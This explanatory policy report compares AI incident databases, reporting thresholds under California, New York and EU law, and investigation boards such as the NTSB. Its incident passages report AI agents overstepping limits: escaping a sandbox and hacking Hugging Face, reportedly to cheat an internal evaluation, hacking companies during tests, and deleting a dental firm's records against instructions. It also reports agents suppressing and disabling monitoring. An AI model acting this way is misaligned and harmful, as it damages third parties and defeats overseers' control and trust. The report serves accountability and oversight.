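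Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and tell others. The database's editors then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, and a biased credit score has a 50 per cent chance. About 53 per cent of the chatbot cases would be listed, but fewer than 2 per cent of the credit cases. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many chatbot entries as credit entries.

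Open submission has also attracted few regular contributors. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named people had sent 84 per cent of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some use alerts and translation tools to look further, but a group this small can't follow local news in every country.

The volunteers have an advantage over a developer that judges its own product, because they are independent. AIAAIC's working group took no money from companies or governments. The editors of the AI Incident Database advise corporations and governments, as Paeth and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't profit when a particular agent turns out to be safe. They may have other biases, such as being quick to believe the worst of a company they distrust. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask what evidence would change their minds.

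Independence also leaves the databases short of money. Abercrombie and colleagues spent hundreds of person-hours on their categories alone and doubted that this was sustainable. AIAAIC reserves some of its data for premium members, and the AI Incident Database asks readers for donations. Checking old entries for later denials is tedious, and volunteers have little reason to do it instead of adding new ones.

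Companies could supply better evidence, but their lawyers have reason to object because plaintiffs could use it, just as they can use candid incident reports. McGregor had hoped that corporations and governments would build a shared network of incident data, but concedes that after eight years it has not materialised as he envisaged. He points to the legal risk, citing a March 2026 case about social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about 2,000 other suits awaiting the outcome. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make the next version of the dental agent safer, but the firm that lost its database would learn nothing from these internal records.

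Incident database editors mainly answer complaints about accuracy by saying that they record public allegations and do not rule on them. This is reasonable, because otherwise they would have to ignore most claims until a court had decided them. But editors must still judge whether AI played a causal role, whether the harm was serious enough and whether the evidence was adequate. A developer that disputes one of those judgements has a legitimate complaint about the editors, even if the incident's title is cautiously worded.

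The caution also gets lost when people reuse the data. MIT uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident from the reports in the AI Incident Database, and researchers can then filter and count the results. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating such counts as comparative safety rates. A count also gives a withdrawn lawsuit, an admitted failure and a court's finding the same weight unless somebody reads the entries.

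## Regulators and reporting thresholds

A regulator can order a developer to supply an account of an event and seek a fine if it refuses, whereas an incident database has to wait until somebody publishes one. But the duty to report usually begins at a reporting threshold, the legal test an event must meet before anyone has to tell an authority about it. The question of whether an incident occurred then becomes whether the event met the threshold, and the developer answers first because it decides whether to file. If it decides that the event fell short, the regulator may never hear of it.

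Developers without a clear duty to report incidents have been slow to do so. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised to Australia for holding back its preliminary findings until its internal investigation was complete. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

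### California's four tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". An event qualifies if it meets at least one of four tests, but the dental firm's loss would probably meet none of them.

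| Test in SB 53 | The dental firm's case |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (its internal numerical settings) without permission, and a person dies or is hurt | No, nobody touched the weights |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | No, the loss is far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Only if a patient came to physical harm |
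| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No, the agent disobeyed its customer and deceived nobody |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that ignores its user's instruction file has arguably evaded the user's control. But the forty clinics would have to lose an average of more than $25 million each for the deletion to exceed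 the $1 billion threshold.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public may also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers. Anyone who files a report is asked to explain why the event qualifies, and a customer rarely has the records to show, for instance, that a model deceived its developer.

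SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs and no procedure for settling a disagreement about the threshold. A court would have to settle it, and could do so only if the state's attorney general sued. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers, defined as having revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to report.

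The part of SB 53 on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the part on reporting does. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads only to property damage, and the model needn't be a frontier model. The broader definition protects more employees from retaliation, because the act covers those whose job is to handle the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't increase what their employer has to report.

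### New York's faster clock

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

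The deadlines differ more than the tests. A New York developer must report within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. If a developer's staff have good reason to believe on the first of the month that an event qualifies, but confirm it only three weeks later, New York would expect the report by the fourth. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on confirming it, and so had 15 days from then to report. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life.

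The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This could help with borderline events, since an agency can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a definition. But the dental firm could not sue under the act, because the state's attorney general enforces it and private parties have no right of action, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day as New York's has the same 72-hour window and essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

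### The European test

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
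- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. If the dental agent ran on such a model, the model's developer might have to report the incident because one patient had missed urgent treatment and become seriously ill, or because the lost records amounted to serious harm to property. The developer could dispute that the harm was "serious".

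The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. The deadlines run from when signatories learn of their model's involvement. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines count them as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

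Signatories to the code also have to watch for near misses. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the Act doesn't mention near misses, but the code mentions them three times, and they can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The company tracks them itself, so an outsider who thinks it overlooked one has no way to check.

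The duties on these developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate reporting rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and those reports go to national authorities.

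### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for tests, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two models involved were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI admitted the hack and its models' part in it, which left little doubt that an incident had occurred. The authorities have since argued about which laws it falls under.

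*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been hurt, and nothing suggested a billion dollars of damage. The remaining test was deception, and an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get out of a sandbox has not obviously deceived its developer. An official could have argued otherwise, on the grounds that an unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of catastrophic behaviours and that the evaluation was not designed to provoke deception. But the officials seem to have read the law correctly, which is a reason to change its wording. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

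OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, unless the intrusion itself counts as serious harm to property. Companies that had signed the code had a better reason to file, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with their own messages, which Hennis finds even harder to fit into the definition. He suggests that the code makes such filings easier, because signatories agree that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording is useful to officials who want doubtful cases reported, because a company that saw reporting as a confession would interpret the threshold as narrowly as it could.

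In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to tighten their security throughout development. Darren Kimura, the head of another AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not absorb the cost as easily as OpenAI. That is a fair reason to scale the duties to a company's size, but a weak reason to omit them, because the breach happened during the kind of test OpenAI wanted the law to cover.

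California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating after the hack and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Boone's account of the complaint doesn't mention a failure to report under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

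In the same year, one set of California officials said that no report was due and another went to court over the same breach. These positions were consistent, because a company can run dangerous or careful tests whether or not it meets its reporting deadlines.

Bonta also cited a later disclosure that comes closer to meeting the deception test than the breach does. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Someone would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer holds most of the relevant evidence.

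### Whether the AI Act covers tests

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office wants to know whether models run in environments they can't escape.

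On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal argument. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore covers neither set of incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives that view some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. Developers could hardly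 meet that requirement if everything before the sale were exempt.

The companies could answer that this duty falls on "providers", and that a company is the provider only of models it has put on the market. If so, much depends on whether the models that escaped were already on sale in Europe. The Act also withdraws the exemption for testing "in real world conditions", but the phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for an agent to reach Hugging Face. The Commission's case looks strongest if it concentrates on how each company assessed the risk of its tests rather than on punishing the break-ins themselves, particularly OpenAI's, which took place before the Commission could enforce these rules.

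By early December 2026, each authority had answered a different question about the Hugging Face breach.

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| California officials, by September | Did the breach meet SB 53's reporting threshold? | No |
| AI Office, October | Had OpenAI supplied enough information? | No, so it asked for more |
| European Commission | Did OpenAI fail to assess and reduce risks, and do the rules cover tests? | Undecided |
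| California's attorney general, November | Did OpenAI endanger the public and mislead it about safety? | He alleges that it did; no ruling yet |

None of them was deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face anything. A criminal case over such a break-in would also be difficult, because the main American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta think that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

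### The White House demand

After Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had acted on real websites, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

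SB 53's definition is so narrow that, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it. The White House's demand, by contrast, sets no threshold, so "incidents involving their models" could mean a hacked company or a wrong answer about train times. Companies therefore still choose what to disclose. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts, and the federal guidance on notifying the government, published the day after Michael's appointment, is voluntary.

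The task force has been more specific about other commitments. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with AI companies for four goals of their non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). An auditor working inside the company might notice an incident that managers would rather not report. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody can enforce a penalty under the accord because it isn't binding.

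At a meeting on 12 November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Victims' reports would help check developers' accounts. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, proposes that Congress go further and set up a reporting system in law. He blames the summer's escapes on faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. If he is right, an official reading such reports would mainly need to know how a company had built its test environment, and could ask about that without settling what the model was trying to do.

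### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems on seven dimensions. The table covers California, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the White House demand. It omits New York because its choices are close to California's.

| Dimension | California | EU | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly learning, with a penalty for silence | Accountability and repair | Quick warning and repair |
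| Who reports to whom | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may report | Developer to the AI Office | Developer to federal officials |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety and rights; security under the guidelines and code | Breaches, hacks and "other incidents" |
| How far the risk has gone | Mostly actual harm; deception can count without it | Actual harm; code signatories also track near misses | Not defined |
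| Enforcement | Mandatory, up to $1 million per violation | Mandatory, up to 3 per cent of turnover | A demand with no penalty in law |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential | Not settled |
| What follows a report | Official review; yearly anonymised summary | Requests for information, tests, orders, fines | Not settled |

All three rely on the developer to send the report. Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system collects more information when it has several kinds of reporter, since each may know of different incidents or different facts about the same incident. Their best example is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. By one estimate, 91 per cent of aircraft collisions with wildlife reach its records. Most of the reports come through one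 central system, but air traffic staff supply 7 per cent and add details to another 7 per cent that others had already reported.

AI regulators could copy this without waiting for a better definition. If an agent enters a company's servers, that company has its own logs, and a hosting company may notice an attack before the developer does. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models requires these companies to report. The AI Act does let a company that has built an AI system on somebody else's model complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. The maker of a coding tool could use this right, but the dental firm that bought the tool probably could not.

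### Compulsion, expertise and secrecy

A regulator's main advantage over a database editor or a response team is that it can require companies to provide information. When the AI Office found the companies' first documents inadequate, it could follow up with a formal request under a law that provides for fines. If CERT/CC had received an inadequate reply, it could only have published its own note alongside it. Confidentiality also helps, because a company may show officials logs that it could never publish.

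Fines vary widely in how much they encourage reporting. Let *s* be the chance that an authority learns of an unreported event and establishes that it met the threshold, and let *M* be the fine. Staying silent then carries an expected penalty of

*s* × *M*.

If *s* is 10 per cent, a large developer's expected fine for not reporting in California is at most $100,000, which may be less than its lawyers would charge to prepare the report. In Europe, the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so the expected fine is €30 million, or €3 million if *s* is only 1 per cent. A narrow threshold reduces the expected fine in both places, because it lowers *s* for every event near the threshold. Companies also care about their reputations, which may explain OpenAI's filings better than the fines do.

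Officials need people who can tell whether a developer's explanation makes sense, and many of them work for AI companies. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but verifies their claims. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Their careers show how small the field is. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report, one contributor had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. The state gains from hiring such experts, but an official who may later want a job at a lab has a reason to go easy on it.

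Political pressure can also come from above. Staff at the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This is evidence that the centre's independence is at risk, but not that anyone has altered a finding. California's attorney general is an elected politician, who may gain more from suing a famous company over a famous hack than from pursuing an obscure failure to file.

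This is harder for outsiders to judge because incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and New York's will be confidential too. California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later, and both must be anonymised. So few companies train frontier models that almost any useful detail could identify one, which will tempt officials to publish little beyond totals. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had read the threshold narrowly, or that they had broken the law by not reporting. Legislators need to know which in order to choose a better threshold. California could help by also publishing how many reports its officials judged to be below the threshold, and why.

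### Open models and small companies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the duty to report on whoever trains the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this misses much of the danger from agents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might not know about it, because a downloaded model doesn't send logs back to the developer. The duty to report within 15 days of discovering an incident would then have little effect.

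Businesses that run agents see what happens, but these laws don't require them to report it. Suppose a ten-person firm downloads an open model, gives it a web browser and a password, and the agent breaks into a supplier's accounts. If the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, nobody involved has a duty under SB 53, however much damage follows. Matias and Zhang would base duties on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and would spread reporting across everyone who supplies or deploys it. They say the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

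Their criteria fit the risk better than computing power does, but they are harder to apply. A developer can count training operations before training starts, whereas two officials could disagree about how autonomous a booking assistant is. A duty on every business with an agent would also produce thousands of reports about trivial errors, leaving regulators with the same triage problem as curl's maintainers. A narrower rule might require any business to file a short report when an agent enters somebody else's system without permission or destroys unrecoverable data. The dental firm could tell on the first morning, from the hosting company's log alone, that it had to report.

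## Investigation boards and courts

Some industries have an investigation board that looks for causes and leaves punishment and compensation to others, because people who fear a fine tell investigators little. A court decides who must pay, and looks into causes only as far as that decision requires.

People can still blame a company when these jobs are kept apart. If a board reported that the dental agent's developer had never tested it with an administrator's key, readers might blame the developer. But the board couldn't fine the developer, and under a law like the one for American transport investigations, the clinics couldn't use the board's report to claim damages.

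### How the NTSB works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and do not aim to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. The NTSB publishes one or more "probable causes" for an accident and recommends ways to prevent another.

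Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the site, copy records, take away wreckage and question anyone who knows something relevant. They can issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence or testify), including for medical records and personal phones, and a federal court can enforce them. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence, so a manufacturer can't take a failed engine apart in its own workshop first. Other federal agencies may run their own inquiries, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause.

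After an accident, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal memos until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed civil aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years under the U.S. Code. A similar duty in the dental case would have required the developer to keep the session record, which expired after 30 days.

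The NTSB has about 400 employees for about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It makes up for this partly by borrowing experts from the companies involved, which it designates as "parties". A party can't send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB the findings, and the NTSB can expel a party for withholding information.

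Parties to an NTSB investigation check the factual reports for accuracy, but only NTSB staff write the analysis. A company can submit its own view of the cause, which goes into a public file. The board members then deliberate in a public meeting where nobody from outside the agency may address them. Under these rules, an AI developer could argue that a customer had caused a loss by setting the AI's permissions carelessly, but anyone could compare that argument with the factual reports.

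The arrangement favours manufacturers over victims. Pilots and their families rarely become parties, while manufacturers get access to the investigation and are regularly asked for their views, according to AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*. After an air crash at the Potomac River, the parties included the airline, the US Army, the aircraft and engine makers and two unions, but the families' lawyers could not join. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that courts have upheld this policy over claimants' objections that taking engines apart spoils evidence they need. The courts reasoned that the NTSB's job is to find the cause, not to decide who is liable. That is a good reason to keep lawyers off the team, but it doesn't address the complaint about spoiled evidence.

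The NTSB also can't make anyone follow its recommendations (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). A separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can impose safety standards on carmakers.

### The crash in Spring, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Police found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. A local constable, Mark Herman, said investigators were "100% sure" that nobody had been driving, according to DW's *US regulators probe deadly Tesla crash*. Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that they based this on the position of the bodies. Police assumed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been in control. Tesla's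 chief executive, Elon Musk, denied this, citing data logs that the public could not check.

The NTSB tested an identical car on the same road. Autopilot needs its speed control and steering functions to work together. On 10 May, 23 days after the crash, NTSB (2021) reported that the speed control would switch on there but the steering function would not, because the street had no lane lines. In October, after examining the steering wheel and the car's data recorder, NTSB (2021) announced that someone had been in the driver's seat. The final report followed in February 2023, and Krisher (2023) describes the evidence behind it in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*.

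| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone in the driver's seat? | Steering wheel bent by an impact; driver's belt fastened; home security video of both men getting into the front | Yes; the driver apparently moved to the back after the crash |
| Was Autopilot in use? | Tests with an identical car; no lane lines | No, it could not have worked on that street |
| Could cruise control have set the speed? | It would work only up to 30 mph there; the recorder showed 67 mph | No |
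| Why did the car leave the road? | Recorder data; blood alcohol almost twice the legal limit; two sedating antihistamines | Excessive speed and loss of control by an impaired driver |

The police described the bodies correctly, but the position of the bodies showed where the men were after the crash, and the constable drew a conclusion about the moments before it. No single item in the table would have refuted him. Somebody can fasten a belt across an empty seat, and the video showed only the start of the trip. But the car travelled just 550 feet, which takes about nine seconds at an average of 40 mph, so the driver had almost no time to change seats before the impact.

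Musk was right about Autopilot. An independent investigation can therefore help a developer that is telling the truth, because people have little reason to believe its own account of logs that only it can read. The NTSB took nearly 22 months to publish the full explanation, and the story of the driverless Tesla circulated in the meantime.

A more recent Texas crash shows how two competing explanations can both be partly right. In June 2026 a Tesla drove into a house in Katy and killed a woman inside. The driver told authorities he had been using a driver-assistance system, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Model 3 Hits Texas Home, Killing Woman*. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published 26 days later, confirms that he had switched the system on but that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB had not yet determined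 a probable cause. Tesla and the sheriff's office were parties to the investigation, and the report lists nobody representing the woman who was killed.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried a similar approach to investigating hacks. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modelled on the NTSB but with much less power and protection. The board could not issue subpoenas. Biden set it up by executive order, and CISA appointed its unpaid members, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

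The board still got a company to correct its account of a cause. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service with a stolen signing key, and Microsoft published a likely explanation of how they got it. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft privately admitted in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, and a company that refused could have left the board with little to publish.

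In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, citing a "misuse of resources". It dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). It also dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecoms companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The department could stop that investigation without challenging any of its findings.

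Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers asked the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the Cyber Safety Review Board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). The board does not appear to have returned. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a law to create a new cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

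A law would protect a new board better than an executive order would, because a president can't repeal a law alone. But it wouldn't protect every member from removal. The NTSB was created by law, and President Trump still removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### England's health investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has stronger legal protection than the American cyber board had, but it covers only healthcare in England. It can compel people to give it information, it does not assign blame, and the law restricts who else can see what witnesses tell it.

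HSSIB set out its position on AI in September 2026, when a national commission published recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, as saying that no organisation can manage the safety of AI alone. She wanted patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. She also welcomed a recommendation that the medicines and devices regulator advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a product.

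HSSIB had recently begun to investigate hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Because HSSIB is investigating a technology rather than a single event, it can look for risks without any hospital or developer having to admit a failure. The investigation would not settle a patient's claim that the software had left an allergy out of the notes.

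HSSIB's independence isn't secure either. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review led by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers and can prosecute them. Hospital staff might then hesitate to speak to investigators, even if the law still kept their interviews confidential.

### Proposals for an AI board

The Hugging Face breach gave new force to calls for an AI investigation board. EU rules did not require an independent investigation of the breach or make developers routinely share what they learned. The inquiries that did take place were voluntary, and their limited scope left important questions open, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 from a research organisation. It recommends that lawmakers:

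- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, meaning protection from legal penalties for those who report early and candidly
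- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

Mandatory investigation is the most important measure, because most of the others either supply investigators with cases and evidence or use their findings. But someone has to decide which events are "sufficiently serious" to investigate. If the developer decides, a board will miss the same kinds of events that California's regulators miss. The NTSB can decide on its own to investigate a transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. The dental firm's loss wasn't catastrophic, but a board could reasonably treat it as part of a recurring problem, given the similar deletions reported at PocketOS and by a Replit customer.

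Data preservation would be the easiest of these measures to adopt. For the dental case, a rule would have to cover the session record, the instruction file, the permission settings and a working copy of the model version. The first three take up little storage. Keeping an old model available costs more, so a rule might apply only after someone reports a serious event.

Attribution would help outsiders who have only their own logs. A company whose website an agent has probed may see a network address without knowing which model was responsible or who was running it. If agents carried a verifiable identifier, the company could contact the right developer the same day. Identifiers would work poorly against criminals, who could remove them from downloaded models, and an agent evading its controls might also find a way to drop its identifier.

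Dixon and Frase proposed a broader scheme in 2024. Developers and other organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public would have their own channel. All three kinds of report would include the same minimum set of information. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, and developers would have to build in recorders like those on aircraft. The public channel would give the dental firm a way to report the deletion even if the developer denied that anything had gone wrong.

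Dixon and Frase designed their scheme partly in response to failings in other systems. American states adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine their figures. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered companies to report such crashes, and recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. Dixon and Frase credit the order for much of the increase. They are probably right, but the figures exaggerate the change because the first counts crashes investigated and the second counts crashes reported.

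By autumn 2026 the idea had political support. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), experts called for a new federal investigative agency. Two weeks later, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). A board with that remit could have examined the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the dental deletion, because it involved no attack.

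### Whether the model would work for AI

The NTSB has about eight weeks of one employee's time per case, counting all its staff. The OECD's monitor adds between 10 and 30 AI incidents and hazards a day. A board that spent the same amount of time on each would need roughly 580 to 1,750 people, and most of the cases would not deserve that much time. If a serious AI case took two years of one employee's time, a board of 40 people could complete 20 a year and would have to leave nearly all individual complaints to somebody else.

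Finding suitable staff might be harder than paying for them. The US government's centre for testing AI models is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new board could borrow engineers from developers through a party system, but it would need enough of its own experts to notice when a borrowed engineer left something out.

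Investigators would also need access to the model. The NTSB could obtain another 2019 Model S, but only the developer can supply a withdrawn version of a hosted model, along with its filters and standing instructions. A board would need the power to demand these and choose its own tests. Running a copy of a model doesn't destroy the original, so the board could let the dental firm's expert repeat a test under supervision. It would therefore have less reason to exclude victims than investigators who have only one engine to take apart.

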